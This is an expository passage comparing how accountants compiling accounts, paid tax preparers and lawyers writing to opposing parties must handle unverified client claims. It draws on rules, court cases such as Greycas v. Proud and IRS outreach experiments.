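The rule depends on what the accountant believes, so on its own it would do little about an accountant who avoids forming a belief. The duty to read the accounts fills much of that gap, because an accountant who has compared £180,000 with nine months' timber use will find it hard to say afterwards that the figure raised no doubts.

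The code lets an accountant issue a modified report instead, as auditors do when they qualify an opinion. This option fits an international compilation badly, because IFAC says the compiler's report is "not a vehicle to express an opinion or conclusion" on the accounts. In practice, the joinery's accountant would have to get the figure changed or leave.

An accountant who learns the truth only after issuing the report has not broken R111.2, because the association was not knowing, but must then take steps to end it. Those steps might resemble the ones in the AICPA's guide from the 1970s. As Chesarek describes the guide, accountants who discover an error after delivering the accounts should consult their lawyer and the client and, if the client agrees that a revision is appropriate, issue new accounts with a new disclaimer. That works if the joinery's owner made an honest mistake. An owner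 who lied about the stock will probably not agree, and the bank may already have paid out the loan.

### The American rules on preparation and compilation

American accountants can now also produce accounts without writing a report on them. The AICPA calls this service preparation and covers it in a section of its standards numbered AR-C 70. Compilation is in AR-C 80. Surgent's *Guide and Update to Compilations, Reviews, and Preparations* (2026), a training manual, places both on a scale that runs up to the audit:

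| Service | What the accountant does | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Prepares accounts from the client's information | None |
| Compilation | Helps management present its figures as accounts, and attaches a report | None |
| Review | Also questions management and analyses the figures | Limited |
| Audit | Gathers evidence to support an opinion | High, but not absolute |

The AICPA introduced the preparation engagement in 2014 because it had become hard to tell who had prepared a set of accounts. SSARS 1 had required accountants to perform a compilation when they submitted accounts they had prepared. Journal of Accountancy's *A bright line in SSARSs* (2014), by members and staff of the AICPA's standards committee, describes a company whose accounting system is online. The outside accountant enters payroll taxes and depreciation, and the company's bookkeeper enters the bills and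 prints the accounts for the owner at the end of the month. Accountants disagreed about whether the accountant, the bookkeeper or the software had prepared them.

Since then the duties have depended on what the client engaged the accountant to do. This test is easier to apply, and both sides must sign an agreement describing the service. But AR-C 70 does not cover accountants who merely assist in preparing accounts, however much they contribute, or accounts prepared solely for the tax authorities. A later amendment, SSARS 27, also excludes accounts prepared as part of a consulting job if they are not its main purpose. According to Surgent, the amendment applies to accounts for periods ending on or after 15 December 2026, though accountants may adopt it earlier.

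Every page of accounts prepared under AR-C 70 must state, at a minimum, that "no assurance is provided". An accountant who cannot put this on every page must issue a separate disclaimer or perform a compilation. If the notice in the 1136 Tenants case had been on every page, the shareholders would have seen it on their tax reports too.

The short legend gives the reader less information than a compilation report. It need not name the accountant, and it does not show whose figures the accounts contain. Under AR-C 80, as listed in Caseware's *Compilation report checklist matrix required elements*, the accountant must state in the report that management is responsible for the accounts, and that the accountant did not audit or review them and did not have to verify the information in them.

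Both American sections treat known errors differently from the international standard. An accountant preparing accounts who becomes aware of a departure from accounting rules must either correct it or, after talking to management, disclose it in the accounts. In a compilation, the accountant describes a known departure in an extra paragraph of the report. An American accountant for the joinery could therefore leave the £180,000 in the accounts and include a warning to the bank. If the owner lets that warning reach the bank, the bank learns more than it would from a silent resignation. Under the AICPA's 1967 rule, an accountant whose client accepted neither a correction nor an amended disclaimer had to refuse to be associated with the accounts.

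American accountants may also leave out nearly all the notes that normally accompany accounts, as long as they disclose the omission and it is not meant to mislead.

### The Stardust Diner

New York courts still apply the 1136 Tenants decision, and they now apply it to compilations. The majority owners of the Stardust Diner alleged that the founders' son, who ran the business, had looted it through unauthorised loans to himself. The diner's accountants, Getzel, Schiff & Pesce, had compiled its accounts and filed its tax returns, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *Court Allows Claims Against Accounting Firm to Proceed* (2024). The owners sued the firm for malpractice and for aiding the alleged fraud.

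The accountants argued that the owners could see the loans in the accounts, and that investigating them was not part of the job. In April 2024 the appeal judges let the claims proceed, holding that "an agreement to perform unaudited services does not shield an accountant from liability". An accountant must act as a reasonable accountant would, which they said includes "reporting fraud that is or should be apparent". The trial judge had dismissed the claims against the accountants in 2023. In *Ellen's Stardust, Inc. v Sturm* (New York Supreme Court, 2025), the same judge followed the appeal ruling and let the claims go ahead, even though one owner had forgiven a loan balance of about $12 million.

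The owners' allegations had not been proved, and at that stage the judges had to assume they were true. But the judges stated a stricter standard than IFAC's. IFAC requires accountants to speak up once they become aware of a problem. The New York judges also included fraud that the accountant should have seen, which is the negligence standard. And they accepted that an accountant may need to give a warning about a figure even if it is true. The accounts disclosed the loans, but not that the son had allegedly taken them without permission.

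### Whether the disclaimer gets through

The 1136 Tenants case gives reason to doubt that readers take in disclaimers. The corporation's directors and shareholders reviewed and accepted accounts carrying the disclaimer at their meetings. Yet one director testified that they had expected an audit, after hearing the word "audit" in a discussion with the accountants. The testimony deserves some caution, because the director's corporation was suing for the money. But the firm also used the word on its bills, and a reader who sees "audit" there has reason to discount a disclaimer in a covering letter.

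Many accountants in those years also worded their disclaimers vaguely. Chesarek reports that a survey of audit reports from three years after the AICPA's 1967 rule found accountants using synonyms and euphemisms where they should have written that they had not audited the accounts. Some assured readers that they had noticed nothing wrong in accounts they had not examined. A 1972 survey of accounting firms found that only 11% always used an engagement letter to set out the work, and 48% never did. Among the firms that knew the 1136 Tenants case very well, 52% used such letters only part of the time, because they thought older clients would take offence.

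Early commentators expected the 1978 standard to help. Hardan, in *Compilation and Review*, thought that readers would not understand the new reports at once, but that the reports would make the accountant's role clearer. Two decades later, clients and accountants were still disagreeing about it. The Journal of Accountancy printed an AICPA breakdown of the causes of malpractice claims over compilations from 1994 to 2000:

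| Cause of claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Errors in the accounts | 33% |
| Failure to detect embezzlement | 25% |
| Dispute over the scope of the work | 18% |
| Inadequate disclosures | 9% |
| Conflict of interest | 7% |
| Fraud | 6% |
| Release of records | 2% |

Claims about embezzlement and scope make up 43% of the total. Both kinds suggest that people expected more from a compilation than the accountant had promised, although some of the embezzlement claims may have concerned warning signs that the accountant saw and ignored, as in 1136 Tenants. The figures don't include compilations that led to no claim, so they cannot show how many misunderstandings the reports prevented. They also omit lenders who misread a report but suffered no loss. A better test would give lenders identical accounts with a compilation, review or audit report attached, and ask how much checking they thought the accountant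 had done.

Surgent tells accountants that the intended users are responsible for understanding the limits of compiled accounts. That may be reasonable for a bank's lending department, but it is less so for a cooperative's shareholders or for anyone who receives a single page without the report.

### The price of checking

Compilations exist largely because audits are expensive. Surgent notes that compilations and reviews can cost less than audits, and suggests offering them to clients who want to "downsize". The manual gives no prices, and a 1960s fee of $600 a year is a poor guide to current prices. The saving comes from the accountant doing less work. A compiler need not study the company's internal controls, assess the risk of fraud or gather evidence, and a reviewer does only part of that work.

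Reading for contradictions takes much less work than verification. The joinery's accountant would have to visit the yard to verify £180,000 of timber, but could work out with a quick division that it would last nine months. Asking the owner about it would also take little work. In 1136 Tenants, even the judges who would have dismissed the case in 1967 accepted that a full audit would readily have exposed Riker. The corporation had arguably not paid for one, but the accountants already had the sheet of missing invoices in their file.

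The AICPA warned the New York courts that accountants might stop working on unaudited accounts if the legal risk grew too high. The corporation won anyway, and more than fifty years later Surgent's manual recommends compilations to accountants as a way to expand their practices.

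## The tax preparer who relies on what the taxpayer says

Americans who pay someone to prepare their tax return usually supply the figures. The preparer enters them, often without seeing a receipt, and the return goes to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The client is the principal and the IRS is the outsider. As with compiled accounts, the preparer need not verify the client's figures. But the rule for tax work is more precise about when to ask questions, and the IRS has run experiments on enforcing it.

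Under section 10.34(d) of Circular 230, the Treasury Department's regulations for people who represent taxpayers before the IRS, a preparer may generally "rely in good faith without verification" on what the client supplies. But the preparer may not ignore the implications of that information or of anything else they actually know. They must make reasonable inquiries if the information appears incorrect, incomplete, or inconsistent with an important fact or another factual assumption. The current text is in *Duties and Restrictions Relating to Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

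Circular 230 binds lawyers, certified public accountants and a few other licensed groups, but many paid preparers belong to none of them. In 2014 a federal appeals court held in Loving v. IRS that preparing returns is not "practice" before the Treasury, as the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility's *Drawing the Line* (2026) explains. Unlicensed preparers still face penalties under separate tax regulations, which contain a similar reliance rule. Under *Title 26 CFR 1.6694-1*, a preparer does not have to audit or examine the client's books.

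In December 2024, the Treasury proposed removing or updating the parts of Circular 230 on return preparation (IRS, 2024). Section 10.34(d) was still in force in August 2026.

### Incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete

Suppose a self-employed house painter tells a preparer that she drove 91,000 miles for work last year. No document contradicts her, but that is about 250 miles a day, every day of the year. The figure appears incorrect, so the preparer has to ask about it. The painter may find that she drove 9,100 miles and typed an extra digit.

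An inconsistency can come from work the preparer has done on another return. The Tax Adviser (2010) describes a preparer whose firm prepares a medical practice's tax return. The practice's books show a loan from its only shareholder. The preparer then does the shareholder's own return, reports no interest from the practice, and never asks whether it paid any. Courts have found on similar facts that a prudent preparer would have asked. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the practice having paid no interest that year. In another of the magazine's examples, a preparer uses a client's summary of share sales without looking at the brokerage statements. That is acceptable unless the preparer has reason to suspect the summary is wrong.

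Information is incomplete if, for example, the painter hands over invoices for January to November but none for December. The preparer asks whether she worked that month. If she says she was on holiday, the preparer can normally accept her answer, because the preparer has a duty to ask but doesn't have to prove that what she says is true.

Circular 230 sets a higher standard for written tax advice. A practitioner who writes an opinion must make reasonable efforts to find out the relevant facts, and may not rely on a client's statement that they reasonably should know is incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent. This distinction is sensible because an opinion contains the practitioner's own conclusion, which is of little use if the facts behind it are wrong, while the mileage on a return is the painter's claim.

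Preparers don't have to tell the IRS that they verified nothing. The IRS needs that disclaimer less than a bank reading compiled accounts does, because the IRS enforces the rule that lets preparers rely on what their clients tell them.

### Errors in earlier returns

Accountants who belong to the AICPA must also follow its Statements on Standards for Tax Services. The current version took effect on 1 January 2024, and the AICPA can enforce it against members (O'Bannon, 2023, *AICPA Tax Executive Committee Approves Revised Tax Standards*). The AICPA's rule on reliance is much like the Treasury's, but the AICPA's standards cover all tax work, including state taxes, while Circular 230 covers only matters before the IRS.

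Both sets of rules cover mistakes in returns the client has already filed. Suppose the painter's preparer discovers that last year's return deducted the cost of the same van twice. Under Circular 230, the preparer must promptly tell her about the error and its consequences. The AICPA's standard also calls for members to tell the client promptly, as The Tax Adviser (2012) explained in an article on the standard's previous version. The painter then decides whether to correct the return.

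If the taxpayer does nothing about the error, an AICPA member may not report it to the tax authority without her permission, unless the law requires it. Circular 230 does not require the preparer to volunteer the error either. But if the IRS makes a proper request for records, the preparer must hand them over unless there are reasonable grounds to believe they are privileged. The preparer also may not knowingly repeat the deduction on this year's return.

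An auditor in a similar position could describe an uncorrected error in a public report. The argument for silence in tax work is that clients would hide more from a preparer they expected to report them, including honest mistakes they would have agreed to fix. The drawback is that the IRS may never learn about the van.

The 2024 standards let a member rely on tools, including artificial intelligence, while exercising professional judgment. The member remains bound by the same duties, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The IRS gave practitioners similar guidance in June 2026, as the journal reported in *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*.

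### Stricter rules for certain credits

Preparers have to do more when a client claims certain family, education or low-income benefits. The best known is the earned income tax credit, which supplements the income of low-paid workers. It is refundable, so the IRS pays it even if the worker owes no tax. The others are the child tax credit and its variants, the American opportunity tax credit for college costs, and head-of-household filing status, which lowers the tax of some unmarried people who support a relative.

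These rules apply to every paid preparer, licensed or not. eCFR's *Tax return preparer due diligence requirements for certain tax returns and claims* sets out four steps:

- complete Form 8867, a checklist that goes to the IRS with the return;
- calculate the credit on a worksheet or an equivalent record;
- make reasonable inquiries where needed, and write down the questions and answers at the time;
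- keep the records for three years, including copies of any client documents the preparer relied on.

A preparer must ask questions if a reasonable and well-informed preparer who knows the law would conclude that the information appears incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete. This is a negligence standard, so a preparer who notices no problem can still break the rule.

In one of the Treasury's worked examples, a 22-year-old client claims two sons aged 10 and 11. The preparer must ask how the boys are related to the client and record the answer. The boys turn out to be legally adopted, and the preparer does not need to ask again the following year.

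Another client says her niece and nephew lived with her for "part of" the year. The preparer knows from social contact that the children lived there for more than half the year, but must still ask how long they stayed, who supported them and what it cost to run the household. A preparer can sometimes rely on knowledge from their own professional work. For example, a preparer who has already done the tax return of a young mother's parents, and established that they cannot claim her as a dependant, need not ask her about it again.

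A third client reports $10,000 of self-employment income and no expenses. The preparer must ask about both figures. Clients usually have a reason to exaggerate expenses, but here leaving them out could increase the earned income credit. The IRS's *Due diligence requirements for tax preparers* advises preparers to question such clients further, ask for documents if needed, and decline the return if the answers do not satisfy them. Preparers must also judge whether the client is credible. A compiling accountant may have to resign over a misleading figure, but a preparer should refuse these claims while any doubt about them remains.

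For returns filed in 2026, the penalty is $650 for each failure, according to the IRS. A preparer who fails on all three groups of credits and on head-of-household status can owe $2,600 for a single return. The penalty is for failing to do the required work, so it applies even if the credit turns out to be correct. The regulation does excuse an isolated, inadvertent lapse by a preparer who routinely follows sound office procedures. An employer can also be liable, for example if its managers knew of the failure or it had no reasonable procedures.

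### Letters and visits to preparers

The IRS has tested whether reminding preparers of the duty to inquire makes their returns more accurate. Masken's *IRS Preparer-Level Treatment Tests* describes experiments that began in 2012 and focused on Schedule C, the form sole traders use to report business income. Random audits had found errors in about 75% of the Schedule C returns that paid preparers completed.

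The IRS used those audits to build a statistical model that flagged returns likely to contain errors. It selected preparers who had most of their Schedule C returns flagged and randomly assigned them to a treatment or to no contact. One group received a visit from an IRS agent to discuss errors. A second received a letter that repeated the reliance rule almost word for word and warned of audits and penalties. A third received a similar letter that also recommended a course. The target was about 1,250 preparers in each group.

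Masken counted a preparer as a success if the share of clients whose returns the model flagged fell by at least five percentage points. Some untreated preparers also improved by that much, so the table gives the difference in success rates between treated and untreated preparers:

| Treatment | First year | Second year | Cost per preparer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 12 points | 13 points | Over $100 |
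| Letter on the duty to inquire | 7 points | 9 points | Under $1 |
| Letter recommending a course | 8 points | Not repeated | Under $1 |

The IRS sent the second-year letter only to preparers with a professional credential, who had responded better in the first year. It later dropped the visits from this programme because of their cost. Preparers who had improved after a letter or visit were about as likely to keep up the improvement a year later as those who had improved without one.

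The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Increasing Voluntary Tax Compliance for Return Preparers* reports on a later trial of 4,445 preparers whose previous returns contained likely errors in claiming the credits or head-of-household status. None had heard from the IRS about such errors in the previous three years. In December 2020 the IRS sent letters to 3,555 of them, chosen at random, and sent none to the other 890. Without a letter, 31.9% of a preparer's returns contained a likely error. The letter cut this by 2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.7).

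Preparers who received a letter claimed an average of about $13,100 less in credits with likely errors than the $108,600 claimed by those who didn't. Their clients' total refunds were about $36,350 lower per preparer. The Office of Evaluation Sciences multiplied this drop in refunds by the number of preparers to estimate savings of $129 million. That may overstate the savings, because some of the lost refunds could have been legitimate. Counting only the suspect credits gives about $47 million, which is still a large saving from 3,555 letters.

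The trial also covered 2,725 preparers whom the IRS had contacted before. Letters, sometimes followed by more letters or calls, had no detectable effect on them. The Office of Evaluation Sciences suggests that repeated outreach may lose its effect. Another possible explanation is that the preparers most willing to change had already done so. A redesigned letter, with simpler language and clearer warnings, did no better than the old one.

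The evidence on visits to preparers who claim these credits is weaker. The IRS estimated that the visits protected about $118 million a year from 2017 to 2020 and cost $3.3 million a year, according to the *Management Report* from GAO, Congress's audit office. But TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that 510 of the 1,297 preparers who received an office visit under the IRS's 2016 plan did not improve the next year. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of the others improved because of the visit.

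### Questions compared with verification

None of these trials compared preparers who asked questions with preparers who verified the answers, or recorded how many questions preparers asked. The letters also combined a reminder of the duty with a threat. Preparers may have asked more questions, reread the rules or become more cautious about claiming credits. The results do show that pressing preparers to be more careful produces a small improvement at very low cost, but nearly 30% of the returns still contained a likely error after the letter.

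Asking clients better questions could not prevent all of those errors, because clients do not cause all of them. In 2014, GAO investigators posed as clients at 19 randomly selected preparers' offices, and only two of the returns showed the correct refund, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2015), an independent office within the IRS. The preparers probably made most of those mistakes themselves.

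Documents would catch some false answers, but they can be incomplete. In one of the Treasury's examples, a student provides a genuine university form showing $4,000 of tuition and related costs. The preparer must still ask questions, because the form does not contain everything needed to decide whether the student qualifies.

Full verification costs far more. The IRS typically audits about 30 clients to investigate one preparer, according to Masken, and there were about 700,000 registered preparers at the time.

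### Clients who learn what to answer

A question can also teach a dishonest client what to say. Suppose a client mentions that his nephew moved in "in August". The preparer asks whether the boy lived there for more than half the year, and the client changes the month to May. The preparer has followed the procedure, but the false claim now looks more credible.

A careful preparer can reduce this risk by asking where the boy lived each month before explaining the rule. The change from August to May is an inconsistency, so the preparer cannot ignore it and can ask for school records. If the preparer writes down the answers, a client who lies in reply to a direct question leaves evidence of fraud, for which the IRS can ban him from the credit for ten years. Many clients are just confused about the rules, and a question helps them get the claim right.

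None of this stops a client from taking a rehearsed story to another preparer. The IRS offers preparers a way to report clients they expect to do so, but AICPA members who use it may breach client confidentiality.

Masken's experiments offer some indirect evidence on whether clients or preparers cause the errors. If clients were causing them, we might expect those clients to leave preparers who became stricter. Masken followed clients whose returns the model flagged both before and after their preparer improved. Among preparers who had received a visit, 22% of these clients left, compared with 26% in the untreated group. In the experiment with the letter on the duty to inquire, 27% left in both groups. Masken concludes that the preparers were causing the errors.

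This is good evidence that dishonest clients did not leave in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence about coaching, because a client who has learned the right answer has no reason to leave. The model may also stop flagging such a client's return as suspicious, in which case a better lie would appear in the results as an improvement. Auditing a random sample of the returns would help to distinguish better lies from real improvements.

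A newer trial has the same limitation. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Reducing filing errors via outreach to tax preparers and clients* (2025) is a plan to test phone calls to preparers and letters to their clients. It follows clients even if they change preparers or file for themselves, but its main measures are refund size and the value of credits claimed with likely errors.

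## The lawyer who writes to the other side

Lawyers often write to people whose interests conflict with their client's, such as a lender setting the terms of a loan or the target of a threatened lawsuit. American ethics rules forbid lawyers to lie to these people, but mostly leave them free to pass on a client's claims without checking them. A lawyer who claims to have checked loses much of that freedom. Theodore Proud, who practised near Chicago, learned this from a letter he wrote in 1981.

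### A search that never took place

Proud's brother-in-law, Wayne Crawford, owned a large farm and urgently needed money. He asked Greycas, an Arizona finance company, for a loan and offered his farm machinery as security. He did not mention that he had already pledged most of it to other lenders. Those lenders had registered their claims, known as liens, so they would be paid from the machinery before Greycas.

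Greycas agreed to lend $1,367,966.50 on condition that a lawyer hired by Crawford confirm in writing that there were no earlier liens. The lawyer, Proud, wrote on his firm's stationery, "I have conducted a U.C.C., tax, and judgment search" (Posner, 1987, *Greycas, Inc. v. Proud*). A UCC (Uniform Commercial Code) search checks the public records of lenders' claims. Proud added that, apart from four vehicles, the listed machinery had no liens except Greycas's own.

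Proud had not done a search, which would have meant checking the records at a county office. Crawford, the borrower, had given him the list of machinery and told him there were no other liens. Proud also did not tell Greycas that Crawford was his brother-in-law.

Crawford defaulted a year later, and Greycas recovered only a small part of the loan. It sued Proud, and the trial judge awarded it $833,760, an estimate of what the machinery would have been worth to Greycas if the letter had been true. The judge took the highest of three appraisals, subtracted 20% for depreciation, and counted only machines that appeared on both lists in the loan papers. The federal appeals court for Illinois upheld the award in 1987.

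### Why Proud owed the lender a duty

Proud argued that Greycas was Crawford's adversary in the deal, and that lawyers owe adversaries no duty of care. Posner, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, accepted this as a general rule. But under Illinois law an outsider could sue a lawyer for negligence if the client had hired the lawyer mainly to benefit or influence that outsider. Crawford had hired Proud solely to persuade Greycas to lend. An Illinois court had earlier found that a law firm owed no duty of care to people who invested in its client's securities, because nobody had invited them to rely on the firm's care.

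Posner reached the same result through the law of negligent misrepresentation. A person who supplies information in the course of business to guide others in their transactions must take reasonable care to get it right. If they don't, they may have to compensate people who relied on it. Posner found that Proud "used no care."

Courts limit this kind of liability because information can reach many people who never paid for it. A careless stock analyst might mislead thousands of them, and analysts who had to compensate them all might stop publishing. Posner saw no such danger here, because hardly anyone except the lender needed to know about liens on one farmer's machinery.

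Proud also argued that Greycas should have done its own search. Posner replied that one search is enough to find earlier liens, so a lender need not repeat one that a lawyer says he has done. A false claim of checking does harm mainly by discouraging the recipient from checking. With only Crawford's word, Greycas might have gone to the county office, but Proud's letter gave it a good reason not to.

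The letter contained two false statements. Proud carelessly repeated Crawford's claim that there were no other liens. But the claim about the search came only from Proud, and he must have known it was false. Posner wondered why Greycas had not sued for fraud, and suggested that Proud's malpractice insurance might not have covered deliberate wrongdoing. The chief judge, William Bauer, wrote separately that the evidence showed fraud. The court also sent its opinion to the Illinois lawyers' disciplinary commission.

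Proud could have written that he had not searched for other liens and that Crawford reported none. That would have been honest, but it would not have met Greycas's condition for the loan. Outsiders sometimes ask for a lawyer's letter because they want someone other than the client to vouch for a claim.

Some states would have made it harder for Greycas to sue for negligence. Simon (2003), in *Lawyer Liability to Non-Clients for Negligence in Transactions*, found that New York courts still required a contract between the lawyer and the outsider, or a relationship very close to one.

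### The ethics rule on statements to others

Lawyers can also face professional discipline for what they tell outsiders, even if nobody loses money. The main rule is the ABA's Model Rule 4.1, which states such as Nebraska and Washington have adopted. Under the version in Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-504.1. Truthfulness in statements to others*, a lawyer representing a client may not knowingly:

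- give an outsider false information on a material point of fact or law;
- keep quiet about a material fact if silence would help the client commit a crime or fraud, unless the confidentiality rule forbids the lawyer to reveal it.

Under the official comments, lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer relevant facts to an opponent. A lawyer who knows of a witness who would help the other side can usually keep quiet. But a lawyer who incorporates or affirms someone else's statement, knowing it is false, makes a misrepresentation. A half-truth can also be a misrepresentation if it misleads as much as a false statement would.

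Some states have stricter wording. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* omits the word "material", as does North Dakota Courts' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (2006). In those states a lawyer could break the rule by lying about a minor detail. Both versions still apply only to statements the lawyer knows are false, so neither requires the lawyer to check anything.

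The accountants' rule on association is also stricter because it applies when an accountant believes a statement is false. The lawyers' rule requires knowledge, so a lawyer who is convinced that a client's figure is wrong might argue that a strong belief is not knowledge.

### One demand letter in three versions

Suppose a pipe bursts in the flat above a restaurant. The restaurant's owner hires a lawyer to demand compensation from the landlord, a company in another state. She says the flood closed the restaurant for six weeks and cost her $20,000 a week in profit, a total of $120,000. In fact she reopened after four weeks, so her loss was $80,000. The lawyer could make the claim in any of three ways:

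- "My client states that the flood closed her restaurant for six weeks."
- "The flood closed my client's restaurant for six weeks."
- "We have confirmed that the flood closed the restaurant for six weeks."

If the lawyer believes the owner but has checked nothing, Rule 4.1 allows "my client states". It also allows the bare assertion, because the lawyer does not know that the claim is false. The attributed version is more useful to the landlord because it shows whose claim it is, but it is only a partial disclaimer because it doesn't show whether the lawyer has checked. An insurer's claims department would probably read even the bare assertion as the owner's claim, since it knows that lawyers argue for their clients, but a landlord who seldom deals with lawyers might think the lawyer had looked into it.

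Writing "We have confirmed" would break the rule if the lawyer had only listened to the owner. The lawyer would know that no check had taken place, and saying otherwise could easily persuade the landlord to pay without asking for the restaurant's sales records. The sentence would be misleading even if the restaurant really had been closed for six weeks, because the lawyer would still be lying about their own work.

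The landlord might also sue for negligent misrepresentation, as Greycas did. It would have a harder case than Greycas did, because the letter came from an opponent demanding money, and a court might find that the landlord should have been more cautious. But a lawyer who writes "we have confirmed" invites the landlord to rely on that confirmation. If the lawyer misread the sales records, the sentence would be an honest mistake and Rule 4.1 would not apply, but the landlord could still argue that the lawyer had been careless.

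Now suppose the owner tells the lawyer that she reopened after four weeks but wants to claim for six. None of the three versions is acceptable. "My client states" might be literally true, and it tells the landlord whose claim it is, but the lawyer would still be incorporating a statement they know is false, which attribution does not permit.

### Statements in documents the client signs

Lawyers also draft documents in which the client makes the claims. If the owner later sells her restaurant, the contract may state that the business has no unpaid debts. She signs the contract, and the buyer can sue her if the statement is false, so it is already clear from the document that the claim is hers.

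Under an official comment in the State Bar of California's *Chapter 4. Transactions with Persons Other than Clients* (2018), a lawyer who drafts an agreement or other document for a client "does not necessarily affirm or vouch for the truthfulness" of the client's representations in it. A federal judge in New Jersey took a similar position in the negligence case Wiebel v. Morris, Downing & Sherred (2009). The judge reasoned that lawyers would otherwise become "guarantors of every representation" in the agreements they write up (quoted by the law firm Marshall Dennehey).

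The word "necessarily" in the California comment allows for cases where the lawyer does vouch for the client's claims. If the restaurant's lawyer sends the contract with a note saying "we have been through the accounts and there are no debts", the lawyer has made a separate claim. The comment is also hard to apply to a demand letter on the lawyer's own letterhead, because the lawyer signs it. A letter that the lawyer drafts for the owner to sign is closer to the contract.

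The comment also does not protect a lawyer who knows that the client is lying. If the owner has admitted to the lawyer that she owes suppliers $60,000 and plans to hide this from the buyer, the lawyer cannot draft a statement that she has no debts. California separately forbids lawyers to assist conduct they know is fraudulent.

When the AI assistant drafts an email to investors that goes out in the founder's name, its position is similar to the contract drafter's, because the investors will take the revenue figure as the founder's claim.

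Duhl (2010), in *The Ethics of Contract Drafting*, argues that the disciplinary standard for drafters should serve the purposes of contract law, one of which is to promote trust between the parties. That is a reason to be strict about representations the drafter knows are false, but less clearly a reason to make the drafter check them all, since a buyer can ask the restaurant's suppliers about debts or hold back part of the price until the owner proves she has paid.

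### When suspicion requires a question

Disciplinary bodies can infer from the circumstances what a lawyer knew. The ABA's *Formal Opinion 491* (2020) requires lawyers to inquire further if the facts they already know create a "high probability" that a client is using them to commit a crime or fraud. If a lawyer deliberately avoids asking, the ABA treats that wilful blindness as knowledge.

Suppose three suppliers have sent the restaurant's lawyer final demands for payment this month, and the owner still wants the sale contract to say that she has no unpaid debts. The lawyer should ask her about the demands, because she may have receipts showing that she has paid. If she refuses to explain, the lawyer must ordinarily decline the work or withdraw. After a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer may normally believe an otherwise trustworthy client even if some doubt remains.

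One late bill is unlikely to indicate a high probability of fraud, though a sensible lawyer would mention it. Lawyers have more freedom here than tax preparers, who must ask whenever a client's information appears incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete.

In the ABA's examples, a lawyer's duty to inquire depends heavily on what the lawyer knows about the client. A lawyer in rural North Dakota gets a call from a long-standing client who wants to form a company to buy a ranch. The lawyer does not need to investigate whether the purchase is legitimate. If a stranger makes the same request and says they have just won several million dollars in Las Vegas, the lawyer must inquire.

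Courts disagree about whether to hold lawyers responsible when they should have known about a client's fraud but did not. The ABA cites a South Carolina case in which the court disciplined a lawyer who "knew" or "should have known" about a client's illegal scheme and had also deliberately avoided the facts. Arizona's highest court refused to read a should-have-known standard into its rule against assisting a client's fraud. In Iowa, the court declined to infer that a lawyer knew about a fraudulent transfer, because a sophisticated, longtime client had deceived him and typically used him only for the final paperwork.

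The 2020 opinion interprets the rule against assisting crime and fraud. It does not cover legal services connected with litigation, so it may not apply to a letter threatening to sue. But Rule 4.1 uses the same definition of knowledge, so a lawyer who deliberately ignored strong evidence against a demand would be unwise to rely on that exclusion.

In August 2023 the ABA amended Model Rule 1.16 to require lawyers to "inquire into and assess the facts and circumstances of each representation" to decide whether they may take the client or continue. According to the law firm Stinson (2023), lawyers had previously understood that, outside litigation, they had to inquire only after seeing a "red flag". Wernz (2023), in *The Lawyer as Private Investigator*, quotes supporters of the change who wanted to show the government that lawyers take seriously the risk of helping criminals.

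The D.C. Bar's *Final Report for Public Comment* (2026) argues that lawyers already had this duty under other rules, and recommends changing only the comments to the District of Columbia's rule. By March 2026 six states had adopted changes similar to the ABA's: Arizona, Maryland, Massachusetts, North Dakota, Oregon and Wyoming. Hoeflich (2024), in *ABA Formal Opinion 513*, reads the ABA's later guidance as requiring a substantial investigation in some cases.

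How much a lawyer must inquire depends on the risk that the client will use the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud. A lawyer would have to look closely at a stranger who wants to move large sums through several companies. For a local restaurant owner with a flooded dining room, a short conversation would probably be enough. This duty concerns whether to act for her at all, and does not require the lawyer to verify each sentence of her demand letter.

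### Bluffing about what the client will accept

Suppose the owner has told her lawyer that she would settle for $70,000. The lawyer tells the landlord that the owner won't take less than $90,000. The statement is false, but Rule 4.1 ordinarily allows it.

The ABA explained why in Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006). *Ethics for Mediation Advocates* (2018), training material from the federal court for the Eastern District of New York, quotes the opinion's main conclusion that "statements regarding negotiating goals or willingness to compromise" are not ordinarily statements of material fact. This depends on whether the listener would reasonably take a statement as one of fact or as an expression of the speaker's state of mind. People who negotiate expect the other side to ask for more than it would accept, so the landlord is unlikely to take $90,000 literally.

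The length of the closure is different, because the landlord has no reason to treat it as a bargaining position. The Kentucky Bar Association likewise regards a misrepresentation of damages as a false statement of material fact. The law firm McGuireWoods, in its summary of the ABA's opinion, mentions lawyers whom state bars punished for lying about insurance limits and for settling a case without revealing that the client had died.

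A lawyer can also turn a bluff into a lie by adding detail. "She won't take less than $90,000" is a bluff, but "She turned down $90,000 from your insurer yesterday" is a false statement of fact if the insurer never made an offer. Ezel's *ABA Formal Opinion 06-439*, a commercial summary, notes that the ABA warns against phrasing a position this way. It adds that the parties cannot waive Rule 4.1's protection, even by agreeing to mediation.

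Verdict's *Lawyers Lying in Negotiations* criticises the ABA for putting this allowance in a comment instead of banning all lies. A complete ban would make bargaining difficult, since a lawyer who refused to discuss the client's lowest price might reveal it by refusing. But the allowance depends on lawyers recognising a material fact, and some apparently can't. Todd, writing for the D.C. Bar, cites a study in which many respondents failed to identify one in a negotiation, or failed to see that an omission could be a misrepresentation.

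### The same claim in court

If the landlord refuses to pay and the owner sues in federal court, her lawyer would have to do more before repeating the six-week claim. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that its factual claims have evidentiary support, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The court can impose sanctions for a violation.

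How much inquiry is reasonable depends on circumstances such as how much time the lawyer had. For this claim, the lawyer would probably need to ask for the sales records, which would show the restaurant taking money in the fifth week. Writing "my client states" would not excuse the lawyer from inquiring. Rule 11 does let lawyers make a claim that they expect to support after further investigation, but they must specifically identify it as such to the judge, a disclaimer the landlord had no right to.

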